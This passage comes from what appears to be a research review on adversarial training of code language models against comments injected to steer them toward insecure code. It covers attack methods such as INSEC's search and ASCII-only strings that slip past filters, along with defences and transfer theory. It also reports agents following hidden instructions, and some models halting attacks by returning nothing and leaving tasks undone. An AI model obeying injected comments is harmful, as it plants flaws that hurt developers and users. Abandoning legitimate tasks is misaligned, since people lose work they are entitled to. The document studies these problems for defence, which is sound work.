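# Adversarial training of code language models: does robustness to injected comments carry over to new attacks?

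## Code models, injected comments and adversarial training

A code model is a language model that writes, completes, classifies, summarises or reviews program code. Most developers use one through a product such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, or Claude Code, which carries out whole tasks from the command line. Some of the underlying models are general, such as the GPT and Claude series, while others, such as StarCoder and Code Llama, were trained with a focus on code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) surveys both groups. All of these models process the comments in a file together with the code, so an attacker who can place a comment in the input can try to change the model's output without changing how the program runs. Such a comment is called an injected comment, and its text is the attack string.

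Adversarial training is one proposed defence, in which the defender trains the model on attacked inputs, each paired with the correct output, in the hope that it will still produce correct outputs under attack. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 68 papers, calls it an effective defence but leaves open which attacks it is effective against. Attackers can use attacks that the defender never trained on, and "transfer" means that the protection holds against those too.

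### What goes into the model

When a code model completes code, its input may include both the prefix, which is the code before the cursor, and the suffix, which is the code after it. The model generates what belongs in between. Language models usually predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it, so they have no natural way to use a suffix. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) solved this with little extra compute. They cut training documents at random into prefix, middle and suffix, moved the middle to the end, and put a special marker in front of each piece. The model still works from left to right, but it processes both sides before it reaches the middle. According to GitHub (2023), Copilot's prompt held only the code before the cursor before this method was introduced.

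Repository context, the remaining part, comes from other files in the project. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of why it matters in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*. A developer wants to place an order. The current file suggests a call to `processData(product, quantity)`, but the right call is `processPurchase(product, quantity)`, which is defined in another file. A completion tool typically finds such code by similarity. In the set-up of *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion* (2025), a retriever finds the chunks elsewhere in the repository that are most similar to the code just before the gap, and puts them into a single prompt with the current file.

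Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also run their own searches. According to Visual Studio Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace*, when a Copilot agent does a text search, every match enters the model's context, even if the agent never opens the file. An injected comment can therefore reach the model even if it is nowhere near the code the developer is working on.

A compiler discards comments before it does anything else of interest. A code model has no such step. It turns the whole input into one sequence of tokens, and each token can shift the probabilities of what follows. Take this unfinished function:

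```
# area of a rectangle
def area(width, height):
    return
```

The likely completion is `width * height` with "rectangle" in the comment and `width * height / 2` with "right triangle". The comment doesn't affect how the existing code runs, but it is the best available evidence of what the missing code should do.

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in *Talking to Itself While Coding*. They took comments that stronger models had written about a programming problem and placed them at the start of a weaker model's answer. Comments that described a correct solution raised the share of problems solved by 17.2 percentage points on average, and comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved 53.6% of one set of problems unaided, 70.8% with correct comments, and 48.2% when one step in each correct comment was falsified. The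 experiment did not involve an attack, but it shows that small changes in what a comment asserts can change the output even when the comment's length and style stay the same.

This dependence on comments is often useful. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that a version of DeepSeek-Coder trained on commented code produced exactly the right fix for 12.77% of bugs when the test inputs had comments and 5.09% when they did not. A defence that taught a model to disregard comments would lose this benefit.

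### Three jobs

In the rectangle example, the model's task is to complete code. Many completions can be correct, and the attacker wants the model to choose a harmful one, such as a line that works but contains a security flaw.

Code classification assigns a label to a finished piece of code. Given a Java method that sorts an array of numbers, the classifier should output "sort". Only one label is correct, and the attacker tries to make the classifier output either any wrong label or a specific one. Malware detection is the same kind of task, with the labels "benign" and "malicious".

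Reviewing code means looking for faults in it. Suppose a developer submits this:

```
def mean(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

To stop a code reviewer from reporting that a function fails on an empty list, an attacker might add the comment "callers never pass an empty list". In code completion, a comment helps determine text that does not yet exist, whereas in review the faulty line is already in the input and the comment has to outweigh it. Thornton (2026) regards this difference as fundamental in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*. We should not assume without evidence that results for one task hold for another.

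### Attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that change the input in the same way. Injected comments form one family, with at least three styles.

Opaque token strings look like gibberish, and an automated search finds them by trial and error. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) presents one such attack, INSEC. Its search keeps a pool of candidate strings, replaces random tokens in them, measures how often each new string leads the model to write insecure code, and keeps the best. The search needs no access to the model's internals. The attack then inserts the winning string as a short comment on the line above the cursor in every request.

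Plain instructions are commands to write or avoid something, for example to use one function instead of a safer one. False assurances are untrue claims, for example that an earlier step has already cleaned the user's input or that the security team has approved the code. Thornton's false assurances include invented ticket numbers, named reviewers with formal sign-offs, and citations of real security standards in support of a false conclusion.

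These styles overlap. Jenko and colleagues start some of their searches from readable instructions or assurances, and the random replacements can leave a string half legible. How odd a comment can look depends on whether people will read it. A malicious editor plug-in can insert gibberish into requests that the developer never sees, but a comment committed to a shared repository has to avoid raising colleagues' suspicion.

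The other families use no injected comment:

- **Reworded task descriptions** change the request and leave its meaning alone. "Return the orders for this customer" becomes "fetch whatever this customer has bought". Ordinary users do this by accident all the time.
- **Renamed identifiers** change the names of variables or functions consistently throughout a program, so that it runs exactly as before.
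- **Structural edits** change the code itself but not its behaviour. The commonest is dead code: statements that never run, or whose results nothing uses.

In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) tested renaming and dead code on the sorting method above. They used code2vec, a neural network much smaller than today's code models. It originally labeled the method "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changed the label to "contains", with a probability of 99.97%. Restoring the name and adding one unused variable, `upperhexdigits`, changed the label to "escape", with a probability that rounded to 100%. The method still sorted the array in both cases.

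### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard definition of adversarial training comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is an input and $y$ is the correct output for it. $\delta$ is a change that the attacker makes to the input, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, $x+\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the pixel values; for code, it means $x$ after the edit $\delta$. $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. $L$ is the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct output a low probability. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause on an input with an allowed edit. $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim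 D}$ averages this loss over inputs drawn from $D$, the distribution of cases the model will face. The outer minimum is the lowest average the defender can reach by choosing the weights.

If a defender could drive this quantity close to zero, no edit in $S$ would fool the model except in rare cases. This guarantee would apply only to edits in $S$. If $S$ contains comments of up to ten tokens, the guarantee would not cover comments of eleven tokens or renamed variables. Even within $S$, it is hard to achieve. The image classifiers that Mądry and colleagues trained kept over 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks tried, but only 46% on small colour photographs.

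The inner maximum is even harder to find for code than for images. Pixel values vary continuously, so an attacker can follow the slope of the loss towards an image that raises it. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't follow the slope directly and has to search among separate comments. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²² different five-token comments, and the worst of them may be different for every input and setting of the weights.

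Adversarial fine-tuning replaces this search with a fixed set of examples. The defender starts from a trained model with weights $\theta_0$, runs an attack against it, and keeps the attacked inputs $x'_j$ on which the model now fails. Each goes back into the training data with its original correct output $y_j$, alongside the clean examples $(x_i, y_i)$. Training then continues on the mixture:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n+m}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} L(\theta, x'_j, y_j)\Big]$$

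Removing the maximum has two consequences. First, $m$ examples, perhaps a few thousand, stand in for the whole of $S$. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a study of text classifiers, identified this limited coverage as a main weakness of the method. Second, the attack found the $x'_j$ by probing $\theta_0$, so once training changes the weights, these examples may no longer be the worst inputs, or even bad ones. A defender can keep the examples current by repeating the attack during training, but each repetition adds the computation of a new search.

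Unlike image classification, code completion rarely has a single correct $y$. The defender has to pick one secure completion as the reference, and the loss then penalises other completions that are equally good.

### Four meanings of transfer

Suppose a defender has fine-tuned a completion model on comments from one automated search. The comments are all opaque token strings that push the model towards writing code open to SQL injection, a flaw that lets a user's input run as part of a database command. Saying that the protection "transfers" could mean any of the following, in increasing order of difficulty.

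1. **A new string from the same search.** The attacker runs the search again from another random start. The tokens differ, but the style and the intended flaw do not.
2. **A new target flaw.** The attacker uses the same kind of search to find strings that produce, say, weak password hashing. This is a natural test for INSEC, because Jenko and colleagues normally optimise each string for one entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws.
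3. **A new style of comment.** The attacker drops the gibberish and writes that the input has already been made safe.
4. **An attack that uses no comment.** The attacker renames a variable, inserts dead code or rewords the task.

The attacks are ordered by how much they have in common with the training examples, but robustness to a less similar attack does not require robustness to the more similar ones. A model that had learned to ignore comments altogether would do perfectly on new strings, new flaws and new styles, but would be no more robust to renamed variables than before. Both theory and experiment bear on whether to expect broader transfer. An unqualified claim that a defence "generalises to unseen attacks" may refer only to new strings, which is a much weaker result than the phrase suggests.

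### Two ways to test a retrained model

In a fixed-set test, the evaluator prepares the attacked inputs in advance, usually by attacking the original model, and then runs the retrained model on them. In a re-attack test, the evaluator runs the attack from scratch against the retrained model, so the search can target that model's current weaknesses.

Fixed-set tests take little compute and are easy to repeat, but they can be badly misleading, as Si and colleagues showed with models that had no defence. They trained BERT, a language model widely used for classification, to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They then attacked it with TextFooler, a program that swaps words for synonyms until the classifier's answer changes, and accuracy on a set of long reviews fell to 3.48%. When they retrained the model on the same data with a different random seed, the number that fixes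 the chance elements of training, it scored 76.64% on the stored attacks but only 1.64% when they ran TextFooler afresh against it. The stored attacks had depended on accidental features of the first model, so any retraining would have appeared to help, whether or not it gave real protection.

Testing on unfamiliar attack families is different from re-attacking the defended model. A fixed set of attacks may include families absent from training, while a re-attack may use the same family that the defender trained on. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports both kinds of test for a defence of tool-using agents. Fixed attacks from five families, all held out of training, succeeded on average 2.90% of the time against one protected model and 1.76% against the other. The most effective of six attacks that adapt to the defended model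 succeeded 7.50% and 5.00% of the time, respectively. The defence held up fairly well, but the fixed attacks alone would have understated the risk.

A re-attack test can overstate robustness if the evaluator's search is weak or stops early, because a more persistent attacker might find attacks that it missed. Under either test design, a successful attack is more informative than a failed one, since a single success proves that the model is vulnerable.

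### Metrics

Clean accuracy is a model's performance on unattacked inputs. Attack success rate is the share of inputs the model handled correctly before the attack but gets wrong under it. For generated programs, the usual measure of correctness is pass@1, the share of programming tasks for which the model's first answer passes all the unit tests (automatic checks of a program's results against the expected ones). Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made pass@1 and related measures standard, along with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. To reduce the effect of luck, they drew $n$ answers per task, counted the $c$ answers that passed, and calculated pass@1 as the average of $c/n$ over the tasks.

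Adversarial training can lower a model's attack success rate and still leave it solving fewer tasks under attack, so the rate can mislead when reported without clean accuracy. Suppose a model answers 50 tasks once each, and a failed unit test counts as a failure. Without an attack it solves 40, so its pass@1 is 40/50, or 80%. An injected comment makes it fail 10 of those 40. The attack success rate counts only tasks the model solved without the attack, so it is 10/40, or 25%, while pass@1 under attack is 30/50, or 60%. Now suppose adversarial fine-tuning produces a model that solves 32 tasks without an attack and fails 4 of those under attack. Its attack success rate is half as high, at 4/32 or 12.5%, but it solves only 28 tasks under attack, so its pass@1 is 56%, compared with 60% for the undefended model.

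Passing unit tests is weak evidence that code is secure. A database query that pastes the user's input straight into the command returns the right rows for every ordinary input, so it passes despite being insecure. Studies of insecure completions therefore also report a vulnerability rate, the share of generated completions that contain a given security flaw. Jenko and colleagues compute it by sampling completions for tasks that have both a secure and an insecure solution, joining each completion to its prefix and suffix, and passing the result to a judge such as a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. The vulnerability rate needs to be read alongside pass@1, because a model that produced only empty functions would score zero on both.

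## How strongly injected comments steer code models, and what simpler defences achieve

Adversarial training needs computation, attacked examples and access to the model's weights, so it is worth doing only if injected comments do serious damage and simpler defences leave much of it in place. The most detailed evidence on both points comes from Jenko and colleagues, who ran their INSEC attack against seven completion engines and then tried several defences that need no retraining.

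### The INSEC experiment

The test covered 16 types of security flaw in five programming languages, with 12 completion tasks for each type. The researchers used four of the 12 tasks to guide the search for an attack string, four to tune the search settings, and four for the final scores, so a string had to work on code that the search had never tried. For each test task they sampled 100 completions and checked them with CodeQL, a static analyser, using queries written for that flaw. In a manually checked sample, CodeQL's precision was 98%.

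The search produced one comment per flaw, usually five tokens long. Inserting these comments raised the vulnerability rate by around 50 percentage points on average, and by up to 60. On CodeLlama-7B, the rate passed 90% for more than a third of the flaws, in several cases from near zero. The attack raised the rate for all but two flaws, both of which the model already produced most of the time.

Users would soon notice an attack that made completions useless, so Jenko and colleagues also measured ordinary programming ability. They removed single lines from HumanEval solutions and had each engine fill them in with the attack comment present. The relative loss in pass@1 stayed under 22% for every engine. Among three sizes of StarCoder2, the larger models lost less, and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct (an OpenAI completion model) and GitHub Copilot lost almost nothing. The researchers attribute this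 to a capable model's ability to ignore the comment when it is irrelevant to the task. If so, attacks on more capable models are harder to notice.

Finding an attack string for one flaw on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct cost at most $5.80, and about six hours of computation was enough for the open models.

Both readable content and the random search contribute to the effect. On StarCoder-3B, hand-designed starting comments alone brought the vulnerability rate to about 50%, and the search then raised it considerably. How much each contributes depends on the flaw. For a flaw that exposes files outside the intended folder, a readable instruction worked 65% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, and replacing some of its words with meaningless tokens raised this to 96%. For a memory error in C, no starting comment got StarCoder-3B above 14%, while a string that began as random tokens reached 63%. A defence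 that dealt only with gibberish, or only with plain instructions, would therefore leave much of the attack effective.

### Borrowed strings and ordinary characters

Attack strings also work on models other than the one they were tuned on. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct wrote vulnerable code 22% of the time without an attack, 55% with strings tuned on StarCoder-3B, and 59% with strings tuned on CodeLlama-7B. Strings tuned on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct itself raised the rate to 73%. Strings tuned on the other two models therefore produced roughly two thirds to three quarters of that increase.

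In this case, the attack carries over between models. That differs from protection carrying over between attacks, but it still matters to anyone who hardens a model. An attacker can develop the attack on a free model without sending the hardened one any suspicious queries, so blocking repeated queries, one of the mitigations that Jenko and colleagues propose, would not be enough. INSEC strings also hold up much better after a change of model than the stored attacks of Si and colleagues did, so a test with a fixed set of stored strings has some value. However, it would have missed between a quarter and a third of the effect here.

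INSEC's search often produces strings that mix English words, emojis and letters from non-Latin scripts, but the attack worked about as well without the unusual characters when the researchers repeated the search on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct using only ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. The vulnerability rate rose from 17.1% to 73.1%, compared with 72.5% for the unrestricted search, and the model kept 98.3% of its normal pass@1. An attacker could therefore get around a defence that removes unusual characters or trains the model to distrust them.

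Adversarial training could have the same problem. If all the training examples contain emojis, the model might learn that emojis in a comment signal an attack. It could then score perfectly on held-out strings from the same search but fail when an attacker restricts the search to ASCII.

### Harmless comments

Inserting an unrelated comment can sharply reduce some code models' performance but not others'. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, inserted one such comment at a random place in each function and measured how many problems six small models still solved. On HumanEval, the pass rate of CodeGen-2B-multi, an early open code model, fell by 59%, while that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not fall.

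The 59% figure is probably much too high. It implies that CodeGen solved about 30% of the problems without the comment, which matches its score elsewhere in the paper on prompts that include part of the solution. Its score with the comment, 12%, is close to its 14% on prompts with only a task description. If the commented prompts lacked the partial solution, most of the loss came from the missing code. On MBPP, a larger set of basic Python problems where the starting scores do match, CodeGen lost 11% and Llama-3 lost 4%. Liu and colleagues ran no significance test on this part of their study, and Code Llama did slightly better on MBPP with the comment.

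A random comment seems to do little harm to the better models. INSEC exploits the particular text of the comment, so a defence has to address that text without making the model less responsive to comments in general.

### Plain instructions and hints

An attacker can also work without a search. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) reports 2,800 trials on CodeT5+, CodeLlama-7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, covering five types of flaw. A quarter of the prompts were neutral. The rest contained a direct instruction to write insecure code, a hint that low standards were acceptable (for example, because the code was only a prototype), or an insecure example to imitate.

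The two OpenAI models produced no vulnerable code from neutral prompts. With direct instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo produced vulnerable code every time and GPT-4 did so 80% of the time. Hints and examples each succeeded 10% of the time on GPT-4, but 40% and 75% of the time, respectively, on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Averaged over all four models, the vulnerability rate rose from 3.5% to 37.4%. Attacks succeeded 62.1% of the time when placed 10 to 50 tokens before the function, but only 22.7% of the time when placed more than 300 tokens away.

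These figures are best treated as approximate. GPT-4's overall rate under attack is 40%, but its rates average 33% across the three kinds of attack and 26% across the five flaws. Both averages should equal the overall rate, because each kind and each flaw had the same number of trials. The ranking of the attacks is more believable than any single percentage.

*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) found still higher rates in ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each of its 700 attack tasks was a small, unfinished web application with a comment asking for something insecure. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of completions contained a flaw of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary programming tasks. Without a detector whose patterns might have favoured the flaws the comments requested, the rates were still about 62% to 79% for eight models and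 46% to 54% for the other two.

The comparison overstates the comment's effect. As Munir and colleagues acknowledge, every attack task handled user input in a risky setting, while most of the ordinary tasks offered little chance to write a flaw. The prompt also told the model to complete whatever the comment marked, and the comment was the main statement of what the missing code should do, so a model that ignored it would have failed the task. The experiment measures how readily models carry out an insecure request found in a comment. Using a comment to override a developer's harmless request is a related but harder attack.

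For three of the models, the researchers compared the pretrained version with the version later tuned to follow instructions. Tuning lowered the rate of flawed completions by only 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 percentage points. Ordinary post-training gave these models little resistance, so a developer who wants resistance has to deliberately work towards it.

### How far the results apply to newer models

Most of these experiments used old models. Jenko and colleagues tested the June 2024 version of Copilot and an even older version of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. Del Orbe and colleagues published in June 2026 but used models available in December 2024. The newest models in the October 2026 study by Munir and colleagues, from IBM's Granite 4.0 family, have only 3 billion parameters. All of these models are far behind the strongest systems of late 2026.

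*CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on attacks from six published methods, including INSEC, identifier renaming and misleading decoy code. Without defences, 18.3% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, 24.1% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 27.1% against the older Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are each company's small, cheap models. The totals combine injected comments with other kinds of attack, so they don't show how often INSEC alone would succeed.

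Larger current models do well against cruder attacks. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) tested five models, acting as coding agents, on 43 real attacks that people had hidden in text on GitHub. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out the hidden instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, did so in 8 cases (19%). The Claude models succeeded partly by not answering. Opus returned nothing in 22 of the 43 runs and Sonnet in 16, which stopped the attack but left the legitimate task undone.

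These attacks instructed agents to take actions, such as applying false labels to bug reports. A model that resists them may still be vulnerable to a comment that nudges a completion towards one insecure line, where there is no obvious misdeed to refuse. In an example from July 2026, Munir and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request for code that let users set their own administrator rights, then wrote that code when the request appeared as a comment in an unfinished program. This single example shows that a refusal in conversation need not carry over to code completion, but not how often this happens. How freshly tuned INSEC strings affect the largest current models remains an open question.

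### Deleting comments

The most obvious defence is to strip every comment before the code reaches the model. This removes opaque strings, instructions and false assurances, and the defender does not need to know anything about the attack.

Removing comments also removes the information in honest ones. When Jenko and colleagues replaced all the comments in HumanEval with empty stubs, their models kept 89.6% of normal pass@1. INSEC causes a similar loss of about a tenth, but this defence would cause it on every request, attacked or not.

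Deleting comments can hurt performance more on other tasks, as the bug-fixing experiment described earlier showed. But *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* also reports that comments generated from the faulty code gave no benefit and sometimes did harm, so the loss depends on how accurate the comments are. When Pan and colleagues stopped models from writing comments in their code, some solved up to 14.5% fewer problems and others solved more. That experiment concerned comments in the output, but it suggests that the loss from deletion also varies by model, so a developer should measure it on the model in use.

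A narrower version removes only comments that are invisible on the rendered page. In the GitHub experiment, stripping HTML comments eliminated the threat, but it also removed all the legitimate hidden instructions that some projects use to guide agents.

Deleting comments also doesn't stop an attacker who can put text elsewhere. Jenko and colleagues inserted the attack string on StarCoder-3B as bare text, with no comment symbol. The vulnerability rate was only 6% lower than with a comment, though functional correctness also dropped by 11%, which would make the attack easier to notice. Comment filters also don't remove renamed identifiers or dead code.

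### Security reminders

Another defence leaves the existing comments in place and adds one that asks for secure code. On GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, this reduced the vulnerability rate under attack from 76% to 62%. The rate without an attack was 22%, so the added comment removed about a quarter of the increase that the attack caused.

Even this modest gain came from a test that favoured the defender, because Jenko and colleagues had tuned the strings without the reminder present. An attacker who knew about the reminder could include it when searching for strings that overcome it. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) audits several more elaborate methods of steering models towards secure code under reworded comments.

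### Perplexity filters

Gibberish ought to stand out statistically. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability the language model gives to each token after the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. A filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a chosen threshold.

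Perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, so a string as short as INSEC's raises it only slightly. If 195 tokens of ordinary code have a perplexity of 4, adding five tokens with a perplexity of 10,000 raises the perplexity of the whole prompt to only about 4.9. Plenty of harmless code has a perplexity at least that high.

Jenko and colleagues found no workable threshold for the filter. A threshold chosen to separate attacked from unattacked security tasks caught over 89% of attacks, but it rejected so many ordinary prompts that the engine kept less than 30% of its normal pass@1. When they raised the threshold until it rejected no harmless prompts, the filter caught no attacks.

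Perplexity filters flag improbable text, so fluent attacks are harder for them to detect. In tests by Del Orbe and colleagues, a perplexity filter detected 41.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless cases.

### Detectors that combine several signals

Del Orbe and colleagues therefore used perplexity as one part of a larger detector. Before the model generates code, the detector looks for suspicious phrases, contradictions of security requirements, and clusters of such phrases near the function. Afterwards it analyses the code and compares it with what the model writes from a clean prompt. Together these checks detected 89.1% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 0.3% and an average delay of about half a second.

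That is much better than any single check, but the test was easy. The 560 test cases were a held-out fifth of the same experiment, so they used the same kinds of attack as the cases used to set the thresholds. The detector gives extra weight to appeals to authority or to compatibility with old systems, which the researchers had used in their attacks. They did not test attackers who reword their comments to avoid detection. With 560 cases, a false-positive rate of 0.3% means one or two false alarms, too few to predict the rate in daily use.

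CodeSentinel, built by Cheng and colleagues, tries to remove the harmful text and keep the rest. It splits the code into comments, strings, identifiers and blocks so that a short attack string is not averaged out over a whole file. It then checks each piece for known warning signs and improbable tokens. For fluent text, it also neutralises one piece at a time and measures how much a small local model's predictions change. A large change suggests that the piece is steering the output.

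On INSEC, CodeSentinel achieved an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.61 for a method that computes perplexity line by line. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks found, and 1 is perfect.) It lowered the attack success rate on the three commercial models from 27.1% to 7.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 18.3% to 5.8% for GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, and from 24.1% to 8.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also lowered pass@1 on clean MBPP problems by 6.23 points. Some of this drop occurs because CodeSentinel catches fluent attacks by testing whether a comment shifts the model's predictions, and an honest comment that tells the model what to write shifts them too.

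Checking only the finished code avoids that problem, but it misses more. Munir and colleagues ran three screening tools on their flawed completions. Bandit, a common static analyser for Python, caught 21.4%; a tool that traces user input through the program caught 32.1%; and a language model acting as judge caught 71.0%. All three together missed 21.6%. No person had verified which completions were flawed, so these percentages depend on the researchers' own detectors.

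### What adversarial training has to beat

Jenko and colleagues do not test adversarial training in their appendix on defences, so INSEC only provides a standard to compare it with. Deleting comments blocks any attack confined to them and keeps about 90% of pass@1 on HumanEval. A retrained model that remains partly vulnerable to comments therefore has to preserve clearly more than that, or protect against attacks that deletion cannot reach. CodeSentinel sets a harder standard, because it stopped roughly two thirds of the successful attacks on three commercial models without access to their weights, and lowered pass@1 on MBPP by about six points.

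Retraining has one potential advantage over both, which is that it could in principle teach a model to use an honest description of the missing code without letting comments make the code it writes less secure. To do that, the model would have to learn something more general than what the strings in its training set look like, and the ASCII experiment shows how easily an attacker can change their appearance.

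## What theory predicts about transfer

The min-max objective guarantees robustness only to the set $S$ of attacks used in training, so it does not require a model to learn a more general defense. Several results from machine learning theory bear on how much protection a defender can expect against attacks outside $S$. Most concern images, and some of their assumptions fit code better than others.

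### Where the guarantee stops

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, worked out when robustness to one set of attacks, $S$, extends to another, $T$. Write $L_S(f)$ for the average loss of a model $f$ when the attacker picks the most damaging attack in $S$ for each input, and $L_T(f)$ for the same quantity with $T$. If $T$ lies inside $S$, then $L_T(f) \le L_S(f)$, because every attack in $T$ is also in $S$. For example, a model that withstands every comment of up to ten tokens also withstands every comment of up to five. If $T$ instead contains $S$, the inequality reverses, and in general nothing limits how much larger $L_T(f)$ can be.

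They did find a condition that limits the gap. Treat the model as a feature extractor $h$, which turns the input into a list of numbers, followed by a simple final classifier. Then

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert\Big]$$

where $T(x)$ contains the versions of $x$ that the attacker can produce, and $\rho$ and $\sigma$ cap how fast the loss and the final classifier can change. The expectation on the right is the "variation" of the features: how far apart an attacker can push them on a typical input. If the new attacks barely move the features, robustness carries over.

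The bound does not need continuous inputs, so it can apply to code. But a defender who doesn't know $T$ can't measure variation over it. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal therefore trained image classifiers to have low variation over $S$, which improved robustness to several unseen attacks. Their guarantee requires variation over $T$ to shrink towards zero whenever variation over $S$ does. The model described earlier that ignores all comments is a counterexample. It has zero variation over comments, but ignoring comments doesn't limit how much renaming a variable can change its features.

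### From one edit to five

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, applied the min-max objective to attackers who combine edits. Their $k$-adversary makes $k$ edits in a row, each from a fixed list of edits that preserve the program's behaviour, and looks for the sequence that does most harm:

$$\max_{q\in Q^k} L(w,\, q(x),\, y)$$

Here $w$ is the model's weights, $x$ is the program, $y$ is the correct answer, and $Q^k$ is the set of all sequences of $k$ edits with their details filled in. The eight types of edit are adding dead code, inserting a print statement, renaming a local variable, renaming a parameter, renaming a field, replacing a true or false value with an equivalent expression, unrolling a loop, and wrapping the code in an error handler. None of them adds or changes a comment.

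To run the attack, the researchers applied a sequence of $k$ edits to a program, leaving placeholders where a new name or string should go, and then used the gradient of the loss to choose tokens for them. With eight possible edits, each program in the training set has 8 possible sequences at $k=1$ and 32,768 at $k=5$. The researchers therefore trained at $k=1$ and hoped the result would hold for larger $k$.

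A short argument shows why it might. Let $x_0$ be the original program and $x_i$ the program after $i$ edits. The total damage is the sum of the damage at each step:

$$L(x_k)-L(x_0)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[L(x_i)-L(x_{i-1})\big]$$

If no single edit raises the loss by more than $\varepsilon$, then $k$ edits raise it by at most $k\varepsilon$. Training at $k=1$ is meant to make $\varepsilon$ small for the programs in the training set, but $\varepsilon$ must also be small for programs that already contain edits. Training at $k=1$ does not ensure this, though it is plausible because a program with an extra print statement still looks like an ordinary program.

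The measurements are consistent with this. The task was to predict a method's name from its body, scored by F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. On one Java dataset, five edits cut the score of a normally trained network from 32.3 to 9.8, and that of an adversarially trained one from 37.8 to 29.7. The adversarially trained network lost 5.0 points to one edit and 8.1 to five, so five edits did much less than five times the damage of one. But the five-edit attack tried only a random sample of sequences, and a fuller search might have done more damage. Edits can also reinforce each other. Unrolling loops had no effect on this type of network by itself but made other edits more damaging.

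None of this helps with an edit that is not on the list. If one of the $k$ steps inserts a comment, training has not limited that step's term in the sum, even if the model is robust to the other eight edits.

The length of an attack string seems to behave like the number of edits. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a chat model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. Their jailbreaks ended in a suffix of tokens found by search, similar to INSEC's opaque comments. They proved that, for a simplified transformer solving regression problems, training on suffixes of a length proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to keep their bound on the error from growing with the attack length $M$. On five real models, training with 20-token suffixes cut the success of suffixes of up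 to 120 tokens by at least 30%.

If code models behave the same way, training on five-token comments should give some protection against longer comments found by the same search method. Protection against other kinds of jailbreak was less predictable. The success rate of PAIR, which does not use adversarial suffixes, fell from 84% to between 42% and 55% on the chat model Vicuna-7B, but training on longer suffixes did not steadily lower it further. The theorem covers only length, so it neither predicts this partial transfer nor rules it out.

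### Robustness against accuracy

If a defender makes $S$ broad enough to contain every plausible attack, robustness to $S$ can reduce accuracy on clean inputs, even with unlimited training data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

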